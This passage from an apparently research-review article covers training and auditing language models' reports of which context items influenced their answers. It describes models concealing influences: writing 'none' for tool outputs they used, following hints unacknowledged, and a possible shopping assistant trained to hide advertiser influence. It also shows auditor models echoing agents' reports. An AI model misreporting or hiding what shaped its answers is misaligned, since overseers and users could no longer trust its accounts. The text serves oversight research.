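| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System-prompt note (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The model trained only on suggestions had apparently learned to choose between crediting the user and writing "none". In a separate check, it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 tool outputs that had influenced its answer.

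The transfer to new kinds of information is weaker than it looks in the table. When the researchers reworded the items, the gain for metadata shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 and the gain for claimed expertise from 0.11 to 0.08. The original metadata gain also depends partly on the scoring. The untrained model often copied the tag without saying its answer relied on it, and counting these copies as credit would roughly halve the gain.

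The trained model failed most clearly on notes in the system prompt. Naming the system prompt in the instruction raised its score only from 0.63 to 0.66. When a note stated an answer as context, the model almost always followed it but credited it in only 2% of the cases where the note had made a difference. This is a serious gap for agents, since developers often put standing instructions and stored lessons in the system prompt. Nobody has tested whether including system-prompt notes in the training would close the gap.

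The results were better for longer passages. The FaithEval benchmark pairs science questions with passages that argue for a false answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited 98% of the passages that influenced its answer and 65% of those that didn't. After training, it credited 86–92% of the influential passages and 21–38% of the others, depending on the training run, so it had largely learned not to credit a passage just because it was there.

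Zhou and colleagues also gave the three main models two items that supported different answers. CREDIT raised their scores from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. But when the influential item was another AI's answer, the Qwen models credited it in only 8–9% of cases. Adding about 5,500 training examples with two items improved only the DeepSeek model, which reached 0.82. In the same test, a rule that credited whichever source had proposed the model's answer did at least as well as CREDIT. That rule requires knowing what each source proposed, which is easy in this test but would be harder with long documents.

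### Other training methods

Other researchers have mostly trained a model's reasoning or its separate explanations, so their results can't show whether a user would get an accurate list of sources.

#### Acknowledging hints in the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues wanted to make it easier to notice when a model exploits a flaw in its training. They took responses in which a hint had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Another model edited the reasoning to include the hint's influence, and they fine-tuned Llama on the edited versions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Llama for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to.

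On hints that were not in the fine-tuning data, the model acknowledged the hint's influence in 8% of cases originally, 43% after fine-tuning, and 94% after the reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning, 6% of its responses followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had not learned to acknowledge hints. The habit of acknowledging hints seems to have strengthened during the reinforcement learning, even though that training never rewarded it.

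Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, judge a model's reasoning by having a second model, the simulator, read it and predict what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, and the researchers train the first model towards the new version and away from the old one. This discourages the model from hiding an influence or claiming one that wasn't there.

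On one set of logic questions, the simulator used the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to detect which hints had influenced its answers. It detected 12% of influential hints before the model received this training and 87% afterwards. It wrongly reported an influence in less than 3% of the other cases. In one example, the trained model wrote in its reasoning that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and answered that eating it was not wrong.

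The training helped much less with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, than with hints in favour of one. Hase and Potts measured this with the geometric mean of the share of influential hints detected and the share of other hints correctly dismissed. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Many stored lessons are warnings not to do something, so models might also find it harder to report the influence of those lessons.

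#### Rewarding accurate explanations

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward explanations directly. They insert a word or an opinion into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In one of their examples, the word "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office" might lead a model to decide that Jordan wants to take credit, not to help. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the decision and M be 1 if the explanation mentions it, with 0 otherwise. The reward is

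r = 1 if M = I, and 0 if not

The model writes the explanation after its decision and in a new context, much as an agent does when a developer questions it after a task.

For inserted opinions, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. If half of the insertions are influential, as in the researchers' datasets, 0.664 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83. However, the paper gives the same two figures for other models, which were trained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed the decision, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. Those models did not learn to mention the insertions in their explanations.

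Training on one kind of insertion rarely helped with the other. After training only on inserted words, Llama showed a weak correlation of 0.178 for opinions. Training it only on opinions didn't help with inserted words, and neither direction worked for Qwen.

A reward like this can also change the model's decisions instead of its reports. When Zhou and colleagues tried a version of it, the correct report was "none" for about 79% of responses, and the model could raise that share by ignoring the suggestions. Its answers became more accurate during training, but its reports stayed near chance, at 0.51. Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the original method because their version left out parts of it, including the balanced data.

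#### When training changes the model's behaviour

The labels can become outdated during training. Cheah and colleagues computed theirs once, from the original model, so some of the improvement may have come from the model changing its decisions to fit the old labels. CREDIT could have the same weakness, although Zhou and colleagues recomputed the labels from each trained model for their tests.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that labels based on a model's old behaviour may do less harm than expected. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a hint or some other part of the prompt, and used a second training objective to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones. Some of its behaviour changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in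 79% of cases with hints, 82% with moral judgments and 63% with refusals. Without the second objective, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

CREDIT may have a similar safeguard, because it trains the model on its own answers. For Qwen3-8B, wrong suggestions spoiled 19% of otherwise correct answers before training and 18% after it. The figure for the DeepSeek model fell from 51% to 40%.

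#### What each method trains

| Method | What the training encourages | Where the report appears |
|---|---|---|
| CREDIT (Zhou and colleagues) | A source line that agrees with the removal test | End of the answer |
| Verbalization fine-tuning (Turpin and colleagues) | Admitting that a hint had an influence | Reasoning |
| Counterfactual simulation training (Hase and Potts) | Reasoning that reveals what the answer would have been without the hint | Reasoning |
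| Self-explanation training (Cheah and colleagues) | Mentioning an insertion only if it changed the decision | Separate explanation |
| Introspective coupling (Guo, Ruis and colleagues) | Predicting the answer without part of the prompt | Reply to a separate question |

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI proposed another approach, training models to make a confession after the answer. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison, that work did not check for false attributions or measure information's influence by removing it. It therefore can't show whether a confession correctly identifies the sources that mattered.

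### Objections to better reports

As reports become more accurate, users may trust them too much. On the larger test, trained Qwen3-8B credited 68% of influential suggestions and 10% of the others. If one suggestion in ten is influential, the chance that a suggestion mattered rises from 10% to 43% when the model credits it and falls to about 4% when the model reports "none". More than half of the credits would therefore be wrong, even though the model would state flatly each time that it would not have given the answer otherwise. Developers could reduce this risk by training the model to use more cautious wording.

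A second objection is that a model can report an influence accurately and still be misled by it, so it might be better to train models to resist bad suggestions. Turpin and colleagues compared the two approaches. Before reinforcement learning that rewarded following hints, a model trained to ignore hints followed them without saying so in 2.5% of responses, compared with 6% for a model trained to acknowledge them. Afterward, the figures were 99% and 6%. Training for resistance therefore worked better only until the model learned to follow hints again. The two approaches can in principle be combined, but Zhou and colleagues leave this to future work.

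Zhou and colleagues also warn that their labels could be used to teach concealment. A developer could train a shopping assistant to write "none" whenever an advertiser's text had determined its recommendation. The labels would make it possible to hide one source while reporting others accurately. Users would find this much harder to notice than a model that always writes "none", which could be trained without the labels. Something similar can happen by accident, as it did when Qwen3-8B learned to leave out tool outputs from training on suggestions. An outsider who can run the model without the hidden source could still detect the concealment.

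The main limitation for agents is that CREDIT's tests used short-answer questions with at most three items, each pointing to a known answer. None involved a long task in which an agent reads dozens of tool outputs and acts on them. The tests also didn't measure whether an item had helped, so a model that had learned CREDIT perfectly would still credit the outdated retry note in the invoice example.

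A developer could instead use measured benefit as the training label, but each label would take many runs to obtain, and the model would have to predict the benefit from the lesson and the task. The small program in *MemCredit* made similar predictions for individual memories, with limited accuracy.

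## Using self-report as a first filter before costlier checks

An unreliable self-report can still be useful if it only determines which context items to test:

1. Ask the agent which items its answer or action depended on.
2. Run a removal test on each item it names.
3. Decide what to keep or believe from the tests alone.

In the invoice example, the agent might name the cents note and the retry note. The company would then run the task once without each note, find that the cents note is necessary and the retry note does harm, and delete the retry note. It would not use the agent's opinion of the retry note to make that decision.

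The missing-record note would remain untested, so the company also needs a rule for items the agent doesn't name. Keeping them all may leave harmful ones in place, but deleting them all may remove a lesson the agent used without saying so.

None of the studies discussed so far has tested these steps together. Zhou and colleagues ran removal tests on every item to score the reports. Pham and colleagues either let agents' ratings decide which lessons to keep or measured every lesson regardless of its rating.

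Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* (2025) comes close to recommending self-report as a first filter. It advises developers to have agents write feedback during test runs, use it to find problems such as confusing tool descriptions, and then measure whether the revised tools work better. It warns that what agents leave out of their feedback can matter more than what they include, so developers should also read the transcripts and analyse the tool calls. For example, Anthropic noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and fixed this by improving the tool's description. The post doesn't measure how often the agents' feedback identified the right problem.

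### How many influential items the filter finds

Suppose there are N items and a share p of them are influential. The agent credits a share t of the influential items and a share f of the others. Then

tests to run = N × [pt + (1 − p)f]

influential items missed = N × p(1 − t)

The table applies these formulas to 200 items, 20 of them influential. It also shows how many influential items the developer would find with the same number of tests on randomly chosen items.

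| Model | Tests to run | Influential items found | Found by random choice | Influential items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 131 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B with CREDIT | 32 | 14 | 3 | 6 |

Filtering by GPT-5 mini's reports finds 14 of the 20 influential items, but only because about two thirds of all items end up being tested. Testing the same number of items at random would find almost as many. Claude Opus 5.5 credits so few items that the filter misses 18 influential ones. Filtering by GPT-5.5's reports finds about twice as many as random choice, and filtering by the trained Qwen3-8B's reports finds about four times as many.

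All these rates come from the same 1,708 questions with a tentative suggestion from the user, and they can be quite different on other questions. On the 105-question test, the untrained Qwen3-8B credited none of the influential suggestions, so the filter would miss all 20. With the trained model's rates on that test, the filter would require 42 tests and miss 3. A developer using the filter therefore needs error rates measured on their own tasks and kinds of item.

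If an item points to a particular answer, checking whether the agent gave that answer is a better first step than asking the agent about the item. Under the rule that Zhou and colleagues use, an item can't be influential if the agent gave a different answer, so there is no need to test it. If half of the suggestions are correct and the model knows most of the answers, about 110 of the 200 items are left to test, including all 20 influential ones. That is fewer tests than GPT-5 mini's reports would require.

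The developer could then test only the items among the 110 that the agent also credits. With GPT-5.5, about 32 tests would find the same 11 influential items. But this shortcut doesn't work for lessons that don't point to a particular answer.

### When asking saves money

Asking the agent for a self-report takes almost no extra compute, because it only adds a line to a run the agent is already making. The benefit depends on how much the developer saves by testing fewer items.

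Filtering by self-report saves little when a short question contains one suggestion, because the fuller check takes only one more answer. Generating a single new answer without the suggestion has a balanced accuracy of up to about 0.97, compared with 0.66 for the best frontier model's reports. A developer who has the compute for one more answer should generate it regardless of the model's report.

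Filtering by self-report saves more time when there are many items or each run is long. Suppose an agent reads 40 files and takes 15 minutes per run. Rerunning it once without each file would take 10 hours, while testing only five files that the agent named would take 75 minutes.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss an influential item. In the example with 200 items, each item has a 10% chance of being influential before the agent reports, so testing it is worthwhile if missing an influential one would be worse than running 10 tests. That threshold drops to about 5 tests for items GPT-5.5 credits, which have a 21% chance of being influential, and rises to about 16 for items it doesn't credit, which have a 6% chance.

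With GPT-5.5, the filter is therefore the best choice if avoiding a miss is worth running between 5 and 16 tests. If it's worth fewer, the developer is better off testing nothing, and if it's worth more, testing everything. The range is only 9 to 12 tests for GPT-5 mini, but 2 to 26 for the trained Qwen3-8B.

The filter has its greatest advantage when a miss costs exactly 1/p tests, here 10, because testing everything and testing nothing are then equally good. At that point, its net saving over either of them, measured in tests, is

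N × (1 − p) × (t − f)

The filter would save 11 tests with GPT-5 mini's reports, 14 with Claude Opus 5.5's, 58 with GPT-5.5's and 104 with the trained Qwen3-8B's. Perfect reports would save 180. Since t − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, balanced accuracy is a good guide to how useful a model's reports are as a filter.

The filter could save the most checking when an agent reads many items, but its error rates are least certain there. Zhou and colleagues tested at most three competing items. With three, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on 500 questions from 0.74 to 0.86, but Qwen3-14B's only from 0.78 to 0.79. Nobody has measured these rates for an agent that reads 40 files.

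#### Lessons in a playbook

Asking the agent first saves far fewer runs when a developer measures the benefit of lessons by including groups of them at random. Every run then helps to measure every group, so testing three groups takes as many runs as testing eight.

The filter does save runs if the developer removes one group at a time. For the same precision, that method takes (m + 1)/2 times as many runs as random inclusion, where m is the number of groups. If the agent's report reduced the number of groups from eight to three, the factor would fall from 4.5 to 2. But random inclusion of all eight groups would still need only half as many runs as removing the three one at a time, and it wouldn't depend on the report.

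A small experiment may also be a better first filter than the agent's opinion. Across nine settings, the lessons that Pham and colleagues selected by measured effect raised success by an average of 10.8 points compared with no playbook, and by 8.9 points when they used only a quarter of the usual runs. Selecting lessons by agents' own ratings worked no better than selecting at random.

The experiment can also save more tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) than it uses. For ACE, writing a playbook and measuring its lessons took 321 million tokens on average, compared with 227 million for only writing the playbook. The selected lessons were shorter than the whole playbook and reduced the tokens per task from 212,000 to 115,000. At that rate, an agent would save the extra 94 million tokens after about 970 tasks. The experiment only works if the developer has practice tasks with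 known outcomes.

### Testing items the agent didn't name

Removal tests on the items the agent named reveal false attributions, but they can't reveal items it used and didn't name. The developer also needs to test a random sample of the unnamed items to find those.

In the example, GPT-5.5 leaves 148 items unnamed, nine of them influential. Suppose the developer tests 30 of the 148 and finds that two are influential. The estimated number of influential items among all 148 is then 148 × 2/30, or about 10. Adding the 11 influential items that the agent named gives a total of about 21, close to the true 20.

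Finding no influential items in the sample doesn't show that the agent omitted none. A sample of 30 has a 12% chance of missing all nine. Even if there were 12 omissions among the 148 items, the sample would have a 6% chance of missing them all, so the developer couldn't rule out that many at the usual 95% confidence level.

The removal test also produces errors, which matter more when influential items are rare. If a test with one new answer wrongly flagged 3% of the 139 non-influential items, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real omissions. Any unnamed item that seems influential is therefore worth testing again.

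The sample should include enough items of each kind, because omission rates differ between kinds. After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B's reports omitted 17% of influential user suggestions, 45% of influential question metadata and 72% of influential system-prompt notes. A sample consisting mostly of user suggestions would make the reports look much more complete than they are for system-prompt notes.

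When one run has many unnamed items, the developer can also remove them all at once. If the result stays the same over several runs, the unnamed items probably made no difference as long as the named ones were present. If it changes, the developer can remove half of them at a time to find the cause. Terrenzi and colleagues took the first step when they removed everything their agent had visited but not cited. The method can fail if a helpful item and a harmful one cancel each other out.

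#### Correcting the overall rate

Sometimes a developer only wants to know how often an agent's answers depend on a certain kind of information, such as users' suggestions. Counting the agent's credits would give a biased answer, and testing every item might be too expensive. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to combine the two sources of evidence in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It uses many cheap predictions and a small number of trusted measurements:

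estimated share = mean report over all items + mean of (measured − reported) over the audited items

Here a report is 1 if the agent credits the item, a measurement is 1 if the item was influential, and each is 0 otherwise. The audited items have to be a random sample of all items, whether or not the agent named them.

GPT-5.5 credits about 26% of the items in the example. Suppose an audit of 50 items finds 2 omissions and 10 false attributions. Counting each omission as +1 and each false attribution as −1 gives a correction of (2 − 10)/50, or −16 percentage points. This lowers the estimate to 10%, the true share.

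According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the correction remains valid even if the predictions are poor. However, with a filter like this one, the simple correction can be less precise than ignoring the reports. If the developer audited 100 items out of several thousand, an estimate of the share of influential items from the audit alone would have a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. The simple correction would increase that to 4.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.4 for the trained Qwen3-8B. Because so few items are influential, the false credits add more noise than the correct ones remove.

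A tuned version of the method, PPI++, solves this problem by giving weak predictions less weight. GPT-5.5's reports would then improve precision about as much as auditing 5 more items, and the trained Qwen3-8B's about as much as auditing 30 more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and software for calculating how many trusted measurements a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as measurements will plan too small a sample.

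*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them. A developer who trains a model with CREDIT should therefore audit it on items outside its training data. The correction applies only to the overall share, so it can't show which unnamed items were influential.

### Where the filter fails

#### Harmful lessons with good ratings

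The filter can't catch a harmful lesson if a favourable tag exempts it from testing. Suppose a developer tests only the groups of lessons that have more "harmful" tags than "helpful" ones. Of the nine clearly harmful groups that Pham and colleagues identified, this filter would catch two, which lowered success by about 13 and 5 points. It would miss the other seven, including the three worst, which lowered success by about 32, 24 and 17 points.

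Testing the lessons with the most "helpful" tags would not be much better. Of the 144 lessons in the nine harmful groups, 73 (51%) were in the half of their playbook with the most "helpful" tags, so testing that half would have covered about as many of them as testing a random half. This comparison is rough because some lessons in a harmful group may do no harm.

It's probably better to ask an agent which lessons it followed than which ones helped. The agent followed the rule about always supplying an answer to `complete_task`, so an accurate report would have flagged that rule for testing. But nobody has checked how accurately agents would answer this question.

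The test must measure success as well as influence. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that another model's opinion of whether the agent succeeded isn't a reliable substitute for measuring success directly.

#### Lessons that matter together

If a playbook contains two notes about cents that do the same job and the agent names only one, the removal test will reject that note because the other is still there. If the company also deletes everything the agent didn't name, it will lose both.

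To prevent this, the company can remove everything it plans to delete at once and measure success again before it makes the deletion permanent.

The opposite problem arises when lessons help only in combination. Pham and colleagues merged the lessons from three playbooks and selected the groups with positive effects. For Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld, the resulting playbook scored 7.9, slightly below the 8.6 scored with no playbook. Choosing from the three complete playbooks and no playbook gave 31.6. They conclude that a playbook's value can depend on keeping its lessons together. A filter that examines lessons one by one could therefore break up a set that works.

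#### Lessons that attract credit

If a memory system deletes lessons that agents rarely name, its playbook may gradually fill with the kinds they name often. These could be general rules that apply to every task, while a warning about a rare failure might be deleted before it was needed. The effect could be stronger if the model that writes the lessons also sees which ones agents named, since it could learn to write more like them. No study discussed here has measured this risk. Using only test results to decide which lessons to delete should reduce it, provided that unnamed lessons also have a chance of being tested.

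The tests can have a similar problem. If a developer keeps using the same practice tasks to select lessons, the playbook may fit those tasks and little else. Anthropic used a separate set of tasks to check for this when it improved its tools. Pham and colleagues chose their final playbook using fresh practice runs. In a typical setting, the ranking on practice tasks closely matched the ranking on the final tasks (correlation 0.89). In the cases where the method chose badly, the practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark than the final tasks.

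#### A second model that repeats the report

A second model that checks the agent's report may not be a good replacement for some removal tests, because it can just repeat the report. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) found this in a study of tracing faults, not naming sources, but the second model had a similar task.

Arslan simulated a supply chain in which six agents each handled one step and filed a report. An error entered the paperwork at one of the first five steps, and another model, the auditor, had to identify that step. The auditor read the initial paperwork and the agents' reports, which named any step they suspected.

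In 95% of cases, the auditor named a step that one of the agents had suspected. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, no agent suspected the right step in 59.5% of cases. In those cases the auditor was right only 4.1% of the time, although the same model was right 60.3% of the time when it read the raw documents instead.

Deleting only the line that named the suspected step raised the auditor's accuracy in those cases to 45.2%. But when an agent had suspected the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Whether the deletion helps overall depends on how often the agents are right. Overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, but hardly changed with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents (63.2% and 63.5%), which suspected the right step more often.

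More capable auditors had the same weakness. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suspected the right step, GPT-5 was right in 5.0% of cases with the line and 28.1% without it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 13.5% and 52.5%. In a second simulation, of software delivery, deleting the line helped even more and had no clear downside.

The auditor also repeated false alarms. When an agent had reported an error that didn't exist, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. It made no accusations in 7,996 cases where there was no error and every agent had reported none. Because those cases contained no errors, they don't show whether the auditor would have noticed an error that all the agents had missed.

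These results suggest that a second model should be given the agent's task and transcript, but not its self-report, and asked to list the items that influenced the agent. This list could include items the agent left out. However, the second model has no run without those items to compare, so its list can only help identify what to test.
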